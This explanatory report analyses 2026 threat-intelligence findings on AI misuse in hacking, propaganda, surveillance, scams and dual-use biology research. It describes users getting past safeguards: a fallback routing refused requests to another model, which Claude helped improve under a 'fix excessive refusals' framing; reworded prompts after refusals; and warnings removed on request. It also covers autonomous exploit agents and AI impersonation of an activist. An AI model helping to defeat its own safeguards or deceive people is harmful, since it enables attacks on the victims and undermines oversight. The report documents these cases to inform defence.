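Most of these hackers relied on stolen passwords, deceptive messages and systems whose owners had not installed updates, and none depended on a type of attack that defenders had never seen. Anthropic also warns against treating the AI's autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions.

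### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how hackers typically use Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much larger group, 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail about what the user had done.

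The researchers compared the behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists many techniques for achieving each of 14 "tactics", which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. The researchers listed each user's actions from a summary of the account and matched each action to a technique. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

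| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malicious software | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Weakening security defences | 55% |
| Moving between computers in a victim's network | 6.5% |

These figures give a different impression from the September cases. Most of the banned users wanted help preparing an attack, especially writing and hiding malicious programs. Relatively few had Claude help them move through a network after breaking in, as GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 did. Yet 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so people with access to an agent didn't necessarily use it for a live attack.

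Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, which can hide a serious case. If someone uses Claude to build working malware but investigators know of no victim, multiplying by the observed harm gives a risk of zero. Adding the factors still produces a warning. The score therefore measures how concerned Anthropic should be and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

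High-risk users stood out for using Claude to work inside a victim's network. The 54 users who used it to move between computers had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 users. Techniques such as extracting stored passwords and controlling other machines remotely were three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as among all users. Common forms of preparation, such as writing deceptive emails, were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users.

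Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation (0.27). The group GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to how it connected those techniques, using an agent that could choose and carry out one step after another.

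This finding follows partly from how the score works, because the score counts potential harm, and someone already inside a victim's network can do more harm than someone writing a program at home. The researchers removed technical skill from the score before testing how much skill mattered, which avoids one circular result, but they don't report a similar test for harm. The study is better evidence about which behaviour deserves attention than about which hackers succeed.

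The share of accounts posing at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Users also used Claude more often to explore accounts on a victim's system and to automate data theft, and less often to build tools or write deceptive emails. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, so the main change was in the kind of help users wanted.

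### What Google found on attackers' servers

Google can check some of these claims against evidence from outside a model's logs. Its security business, Mandiant, investigates break-ins for victims, and its researchers sometimes find servers that attackers have accidentally left open to the internet.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said attackers were moving from early experiments to using AI on an industrial scale. Its report included what Google called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims, but their own errors probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, which fixed it.

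Google's September report describes an attacker who got into an organisation's cloud systems and used a group of AI agents to plan, build and run a password-theft campaign in less than six hours. The campaign collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the agents managed the search for weak systems and fixed problems as they arose. Google also found a system on an exposed server that was managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and access keys.

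Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. In the same month, Anthropic reported operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. The two findings are compatible if Google counts a system as fully autonomous only when no person takes part at any stage. For example, a person may pick the target, leave an agent to attack it unsupervised for a day, and then decide what to do with the stolen data.

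By November, Google's researchers had found a server running a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models. When a maker of popular web software released a security update, exploit_agent compared the old and new code, worked out which flaw the update fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google said attackers had automated this work "without a human in the loop for the first time". The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and had left comments in Russian.

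The discovery is good evidence that an attacker had built such a system and was targeting real organisations, but weaker evidence of how well the system worked. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google doesn't show that exploit_agent's exploits led to the thefts. Google also doesn't give the number of victims or name the operator. The system also targeted flaws that software makers had already fixed, which are easier to find than zero-days because the updates provide clues.

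Google's claim was about finding and exploiting flaws, which is only part of an intrusion, so TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, overstates it. Google expects sophisticated attacks that are autonomous throughout to appear within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

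Attackers can get such systems for free. Google and Anthropic both found hackers using open-source frameworks designed for penetration testing. In these tests, a company pays experts to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The FBI warned in November that attackers had used one of these frameworks since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Google found that the frameworks leave plenty of traces because they put speed ahead of stealth. That helps defenders for now, but Google expects the attacks to become harder to detect.

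Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as an agent that looked for targets, gathered tools and started attacks on its own. But the confirmed damage came from intrusions that the hacker carried out manually, so in this case the agent's independence is a poor guide to how much harm it caused.

Some AI-generated exploits don't work. After the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and security teams still had to test them. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of about 8 a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to that increase, but the count doesn't show how people made the exploits.

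### Did AI make hackers faster or more capable?

OpenAI concluded in its October 2025 report that threat actors were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and that its models weren't giving them new offensive abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that AI had given lone criminals and activists abilities that only states used to have. Models improved considerably in the eleven months between the two reports, so both companies could have been right at the time.

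But the disagreement began before 2026, so the difference in dates can't fully explain it. Two months before OpenAI's report, Anthropic claimed that people with few technical skills were using AI to develop ransomware, which would once have required years of training.

The two companies may partly mean different things by a new ability. OpenAI's conclusion fits if the term means a kind of attack that didn't exist before, and Anthropic's fits if it means something a particular person couldn't do before. Ransomware is an old kind of program, so a model that writes it gives a new ability only in the second sense, to a person who couldn't have written it alone. The conclusions conflict only if OpenAI also meant that its models weren't helping unskilled people do things they couldn't do before.

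OpenAI and Anthropic also studied different users. OpenAI described misuse of its own models, while many of Anthropic's cases came from Claude Code, which can carry out an attack as well as advise on one. For its September report, Anthropic selected the most notable cases from its service. A company that looks at its most advanced attackers will see more new abilities than one that looks at a broader group, and the people using the 832 accounts Anthropic studied mostly wanted help writing and hiding malicious programs.

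Evidence that models can do more than speed up familiar work has grown since 2025. In November of that year, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported malicious programs that queried a language model while running to write new code or disguise themselves, though Google considered this an early development. The zero-day work in 2026 is more significant. Criminals developed one working exploit with AI, the activist developed another with Claude, and GTG-10007 searched for flaws continuously. Skilled people could already find such flaws without AI, but models let more hackers do this work, or at least let hackers do much more of it. OpenAI's 2025 conclusion is therefore too narrow to describe hacking in late 2026.

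Anthropic's claim about skill is harder to establish, because it would require knowing what the same people could have achieved without AI. GTG-20006 appears to be part of a national espionage service. The suspected ShinyHunters members belong to a collective that has carried out several large thefts, and at least one member of GTG-10007 had worked in security. Even the activist might have been an experienced programmer. These cases are convincing evidence that AI lets a few people do work that would previously have needed a team, but they don't show that beginners can now do the same.

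The best evidence that AI has changed how much skill hacking requires is less direct. Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters suspects often seemed not to understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to Claude. Skill and risk were also only weakly correlated among the 832 accounts, as one would expect if AI were making skill less important. But the risk score doesn't measure success, so skilled hackers could still succeed much more often than unskilled ones with the same score.

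There is less disagreement about the attackers' methods. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in November that most attackers were still targeting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Anthropic also says the methods are familiar but the economics have changed.

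By making attacks faster and cheaper, AI can create new victims even if it teaches hackers no new methods. Suppose a company takes ten days to install a security update, and attackers need fourteen days to turn that update into an exploit. The company is protected before the exploit is ready, but if an AI agent does the attackers' work in one day, the company is exposed for nine days. Similarly, a criminal who expects to make $5,000 from an attack would not spend $10,000 on skilled labour, but would go ahead if agents cut the cost to $1,000. These figures are invented. Small organisations that were never worth a skilled hacker's time may therefore be among those most affected.

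## What do the reports show about propaganda, surveillance and fraud?

AI also makes propaganda easier to write, but propagandists still have to get people to read it. In May 2024, Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal threat investigator, said that AI helped influence operations produce more text and better translations but didn't solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). The cases since then mostly support his assessment.

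### How the Breakout Scale works

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 based on how far an operation's content spreads. Ben Nimmo developed the scale before the 2020 US election, while working for the social media research company Graphika, according to Estadão's *Quem é o investigador da OpenAI que combate desinformação política*.

Content in Category 1 stays within a single community on a single platform. In Category 2, it appears on several platforms but gets what OpenAI calls "no breakout or minimal engagement". In Category 3, content on several platforms shows some signs of reaching real audiences, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. An operation reaches Category 4 when mainstream media carry its content, and Category 5 when politicians or other public figures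 respond to it. A Category 6 operation leads to a policy response, violence or some other concrete action, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

The scale gives a rough way to compare cases over time, though it doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or how much AI contributed. None of the five operations that OpenAI reported in May 2024 rated above Category 2. In February 2026, OpenAI placed two operations at the low end of Category 4. Eight months later, it reported its first Category 5.

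### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation it named "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it named "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark targeted countries across Latin America. Much of its activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and some to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

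The operation had its own think tank, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators appear to have run it through an invented person, "Mia Clark". Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they hired local people, who seem to have done their research in good faith, unaware that they worked for Russians. The staff interviewed regional experts and wrote up the results. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre produced more than 60 articles, many with original research.

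According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the Russians controlled the centre, and weren't just watching it, because their internal reports discussed salaries and whom to hire or fire.

The Russian operation behind the supposed Israeli expert community, which OpenAI had exposed in August 2026, made much less effort. Avcıoğlu (2026) reports in *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the community's website were copies. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3. An outsider can expose copied articles with a simple search, whereas genuine research by real employees gives few clues about who is paying for it.

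But the centre's articles don't seem to be the reason for Dark Clark's high rating, which is based on public comments by politicians in several countries. The clearest example began with forged emails. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as the education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Ukrainian nationalists admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

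According to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet then reported that one such event had taken place at a school. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

The operators claimed similar successes elsewhere. According to Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, they said they had used another forged email address to persuade schools in Ecuador to hold ceremonies of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. They also spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During anti-government protests in Bolivia, they spread another fake recording, in which a water company employee warned that the government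 would soon declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial.

### Did the operators do what they claimed?

The operators made these claims in reports to an unknown superior and also asked ChatGPT to help find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI therefore compared the claims with news stories, fact-checks and official statements. It found press coverage that matched the Peruvian and Ecuadorian stories and a denial from Ecuador's education ministry, but it couldn't corroborate all the claims.

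A matching news story is limited evidence that the operators did what they reported, because they could have searched the news for incidents to claim. The ministry's denial suggests that the instructions were forged, but it doesn't identify the forger.

The evidence is strongest for the fake documents and recordings. The operators used ChatGPT to write "leaked" documents and audio scripts, some of which circulated online, so OpenAI could compare a draft with the finished forgery. In the Peruvian case, an internal report written before the first newspaper story would be similarly convincing. The Polish politician certainly spoke, but the Category 5 rating also depends on the link between the Russians' emails and the school event, which is less certain.

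The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write the internal reports. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign content. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said they were using AI as a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught", KIOS reports.

OpenAI therefore gave its highest rating so far to an operation that could have managed largely without its models. Closing the accounts deprived the operators of a writing assistant and the source of some forgeries, but they could still pay researchers and send false emails. In this case, monitoring was much more useful for documenting the operation than for stopping it.

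### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation relied on ChatGPT more directly. Its operators invented seven Western journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mainly about the US-Iran conflict, and to write emails offering the articles to editors.

OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. The articles became more frequent after the war between the two countries began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). One of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, called himself "an American freelance writer", but Instagram's transparency information placed his account in Iran.

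Some outlets chose what to publish more carefully than others. KIOS, citing NBC News, reports that Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors and later removed their author pages. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can post without prior staff review. The total of almost 100 therefore includes unreviewed posts as well as articles that editors accepted. It may also count an article more than once if several outlets carried it. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read the articles.

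The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The same group used the same company's models for both, so better AI can't easily explain the difference.

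OpenAI thought the operation looked like a commercial company's work for a client, though it couldn't identify the company. The operators used misleading calculations to inflate their results in internal reports, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. A contractor trying to keep a client would have an obvious motive to inflate results.

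OpenAI says that both October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Linvill thinks AI did more than save the Iranians work, because it helped them write English that legitimate outlets would publish. He said a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. These views are compatible. Planting articles under false names is an old method, but poor English would once have exposed many of these authors.

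### A thousand fake accounts and a few real newsrooms

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, which range from state broadcasters to one man's batches of tweets. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. The table compares several of these operations with the two from OpenAI's October report.

| Operation | Scale | Known reach | Category |
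|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Over 60 articles from a front think tank, plus forged emails, documents and recordings | News coverage, official denials and comments by politicians | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines: articles | Almost 100 articles under seven names | About a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines: comments | Batches of comments in two languages | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts and online posts | National radio audience of unknown size; local news outlets | 4 |
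| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Matching videos on several channels; no wider spread found | 3 |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | No spread to real communities found | 2 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement | 2 |
| Kenyan political tweets | Batches of 50 tweets | Stayed on one platform | 1 |
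| Russian state-media desks | Four Claude accounts | From a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to live television copy | None given |

The operators of the Malaysian platform used Claude to build a system that drew on census data and millions of voter records to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They focused on divisions over race, religion and royalty. Anthropic linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The operators also fabricated intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and civil society groups.

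The operators' control panel let a user choose how many artificial views to give a post or account. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The panel recorded millions of views for a senior government official, but Anthropic couldn't verify the figures. Even if they were accurate, artificial views aren't evidence that anyone read the posts. Claude refused several requests, and in one case identified a document as material for political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued.

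The Russian state-media workers already had an audience. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles. The same person also spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Related channels repeated stories to make them seem independently confirmed. In one state-media case, Claude marked claims as unverified and the user told it to remove the warnings.

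Another user, an employee of a state-owned broadcaster, had Claude write captions, voiceover scripts and headlines, and at least one piece of this work went on air. Anthropic couldn't determine what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude. It could show that the text reached real broadcasters, but it had little evidence about the audience. The outlets would have kept publishing without Claude, and the model's main effect was to let one employee do more of the work.

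A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had a similar advantage because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the pro-Russian and anti-French material that the user produced every day, as though local journalists had written it. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators of Dark Clark asked ChatGPT about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation, but OpenAI did not attribute the operation to it.

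By contrast, one person ran the Bangladeshi operation, rotating through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection and usage limits. The operator used a program to prompt Claude for batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts. A hundred such batches would account for the totals Anthropic found. The operator planned to turn the stories into livestreams for rural supporters of the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

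Anthropic put this operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence that the material had spread beyond them. OpenAI's wording seems to put it in Category 2. A one-category difference between two companies' ratings may therefore reflect how they read the scale.

### What decides how far propaganda spreads?

The French agency published about 90 times as many articles as Bogus Bylines but ended up two categories lower. Its network rewrote the same news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, in about 20 languages. It promoted the articles through more than 300 X accounts, but very few people read them.

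In an operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram brand, someone generated seven posts from a single ChatGPT prompt, and six X accounts published them. The most popular post got over 150,000 views and the least popular got 57. The accounts ranged from 827 followers to more than 600,000, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*. Differences in the posts' wording may have had some effect, but account size is a much more likely explanation for such a large gap.

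OpenAI also found that publishing in real outlets helped a likely Russian operation aimed at Africa. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none. But African news websites published long articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles and no credible evidence that he existed. It put the operation at the low end of Category 4.

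After exposing 30 influence operations, OpenAI says that operations that get content into real media tend to reach further than ones that rely on fake social media accounts. The ratings alone can't prove this, because the scale automatically puts any operation that gets into mainstream media in Category 4. An article in a small regional outlet can therefore earn a higher rating than a video that more people watch. For example, an earlier operation's AI newsreader collected about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them.

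Early enforcement also complicates the comparison. Anthropic closed several operations, including the French agency's network, before they could build an audience, so some high-volume operations might have spread further with more time. Still, like the ratings, the large difference within the Rybar-linked operation and the poor results of the Iranian comments suggest that an established audience matters much more than the amount of text. AI helps most when it gets an operation into an outlet that already has readers, as it probably did for the Iranians.

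### Surveillance and intimidation

Some operations also collect information about particular people, and the Breakout Scale is a poor measure of the harm these operations do. Anthropic rated one operation Category 2 and linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. The rating reflects how the group distributed its propaganda but not what it learned about people inside Iran.

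The operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels and used Claude to profile people in the country. They grouped these people by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to each group. They also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. A leak of such files could endanger people even if the propaganda never reached them.

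The group also impersonated a real activist. It had an AI agent study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

The user in Bangui also combined propaganda with surveillance, regularly updating information on opposition politicians in the Central African Republic. The user wanted Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

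Status reports from a user linked to law enforcement described much larger Chinese operations. The user called them "cyber special operations" and described dozens of tactics for silencing critics in China and abroad. Operators filed abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forged documents, and posed as American officials to intimidate people. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics, including some aimed at dissidents outside China. This supports the user's general account but doesn't confirm the number of staff or that the same organisation was behind every incident.

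The same user had asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it.

Other users, probably in China, drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong company to invite American state officials and policy analysts to take part in paid consultations. The drafts included flattery and proposed moving the conversation to a video call. One user also asked how to install software that swaps faces in live video. OpenAI thought the emails resembled an approach by a foreign intelligence service, but it couldn't tell whether anyone had sent them and found no evidence that a target had replied.

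### Two scams and their unknown losses

OpenAI divides a typical scam into a "ping", which makes contact with a target, a "zing", which stirs up emotion, and a "sting", which takes the money. The Cambodian romance scammers aimed advertisements for their dating service, Klub Romantis, at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The chatbot receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

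Staff there used ChatGPT to write romantic messages, and persuaded the men to complete "missions" that required larger and larger payments. A man might pay for a VIP card, for instance, or for a hotel deposit. The scammers then invented a final fee, and blocked the victim once he had sent as much as they thought he could. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an imaginary data error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200.)

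OpenAI describes the scam as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". Both this figure and the scammers' own unverified figures are estimates, and the total losses are unknown.

The scammers who posed as lawyers invented at least six law firms and promised to charge nothing until they had recovered a victim's stolen money. They then asked for deposits, consultation fees or a 15% "service fee" in advance. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for a reply in the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make false attorney registration records and bar association membership cards. Bogus confidentiality agreements discouraged victims from asking anyone else for advice.

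The scammers' messages suggested that individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The FBI warned that the scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly. A letter in fluent English could be enough to convince them that a fake lawyer was real, so AI may have helped the scammers considerably, even though the scheme was old.

The romance scammers seem to have found many of their victims through targeted advertisements. OpenAI judges that how scammers distribute their messages contributes significantly to their success, however much AI they use, but it cautions that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

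## What do the reports show about biological and conventional weapons?

Harmful intent is usually harder to recognize in conversations about biological research than in a scammer's messages. Investigators can read a long series of these conversations and still not know whether the user meant any harm. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five such cases. The company believes it is the first to publish evidence that people may have misused its products to develop biological weapons.

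Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them at risk. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, it withheld these details partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims.

### A blocked application and an investigation

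In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, and this project concerned the virus's ability to spread and evade the immune system. Such work can help people develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

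The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, so Claude gave no help with it. Anthropic investigated anyway, because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave access to language models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations and used a service with zero data retention, which hid what users wrote. Its developers also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

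Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for an improved fallback, because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued too, and Claude helped edit some of its written results, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. Anthropic doesn't name the model or estimate the uplift. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said the company didn't know whether the scientists intended the research for weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. But he found it concerning that a military institution was doing this kind of work.

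### Bird flu research on weaker models

Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude to study how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. The research plan was at a very early stage, but Anthropic thought the group probably had samples of the virus.

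The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Claude helped to plan studies, analyse data, decide which experiments to do first and edit the write-up. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Both belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, which have lighter safeguards. Anthropic says its classifiers would have blocked the work on stronger models and that they kept the researcher on weak ones. That is plausible, though people also choose small models because they are cheap. The researcher was still able to discuss a possible pandemic virus at length on the models with the lightest safeguards.

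Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and much lower than a stronger model would have provided. It describes the help as "primarily clerical", which fits editing better than planning and ranking experiments, because those tasks involve scientific judgement even if a weak model does them badly. Anthropic based its estimate on the conversations and on tests of the two models' capabilities, and nobody knows how the researcher would have done without the models.

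### A poxvirus application that went through

The third case involved a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, and no blocking. A customer of a reseller used it to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The work was for a state-associated laboratory that had high-containment facilities and planned to use live viruses.

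Anthropic's classifiers let the application through because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. Such work can be worth allowing because many vaccines contain weakened viruses. But Anthropic points out that the same understanding is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or increase a virus's ability to cause disease. Even careful readers can mistake the aim of such research. The physician Céline Gounder's summary in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the applicant as trying to help the viruses evade immune defences, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's account.

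More than a dozen unrelated customers used the account, together exchanging tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Its operators connected through some of the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. That was a reason to suspect the reseller, but little reason to suspect the scientist, who may have only wanted access to Claude.

### Toxins and the limits of a classifier

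The last two cases involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person as a virus can. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones, with the stated goal of developing painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Some of the molecules were related to toxins whose export many countries control because they could incapacitate people. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme, also largely for therapeutic purposes. They wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the identities of some of the toxins and viral proteins vague.

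Anthropic says its biology classifier let most of this work through by design. The classifier is meant to stop novices from obtaining known biological weapons. Anthropic had a similar concern when it introduced protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, that the model might help people with only basic scientific training. A specialist who designs a new molecule needs different help and asks different questions. Anthropic doesn't name the model or give a separate estimate of uplift in either toxin case. It says only that Claude's help across the dual-use research it has found ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research.

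These cases show the dual-use problem more clearly than the bank email did. The sender of that email could have been lying about running staff training, but a toxin researcher can describe the work truthfully, and sincerely hope to make a painkiller, while producing results that somebody else could use as a weapon. Anthropic concludes that in such highly technical fields a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only to verified users. Guerra, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, makes a similar proposal for biological data in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Tiers of access would reserve the data most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. Axios notes that restricting public access could slow scientific progress.

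### Can anything else reveal intent?

If a developer can't tell a request's purpose from its wording, it has to look at who sent the request and how. Anthropic relied mainly on the user's region, institution and efforts to hide.

Region is the weakest of these signals. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* explains that Anthropic doesn't allow people in China, Iran, Russia and some other countries to use Claude. A scientist in one of these countries has to disguise their location to use it, whether they are studying malaria or building a weapon. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in 1,000 scientists using Claude from barred countries works on a weapons programme. If all 1,000 use a VPN, detecting a VPN leaves the chance that a given scientist works on weapons at one in 1,000. Anthropic banned the accounts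 in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, so those bans don't establish that anyone misused biology.

Knowing a user's institution helps somewhat more. If weapons scientists in the example were ten times as likely as the others to work at a military institute, learning that a user worked at one would raise the chance that the user was a weapons scientist to about one in 100. But Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that a military affiliation doesn't make research offensive, since the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. He added that the pathogens in these cases already occur naturally and threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself.

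Anthropic's own figures support his caution. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, which isn't evidence of a weapons programme, and Anthropic doesn't say how many.

A scientist's innocent explanation isn't conclusive either. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom, Anthropic notes, thought their work was basic or defensive. A Claude user could similarly be honest about an experiment's purpose but wrong about the programme it serves. The user's institution is therefore better evidence of what might happen to the results than of what the user intends.

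Experts disagree more sharply about why users hid their identities or locations. Koblentz told Gounder that people might get around access controls to keep a weapons programme secret, or just because they are scientists who want the best tools for their careers. An unnamed expert in AI and biosecurity thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help that Americans and Europeans already get. Koblentz would want to see a researcher's publications, funding and affiliations before judging. Wain-Hobson objects that the users prevented this check by concealing who they were.

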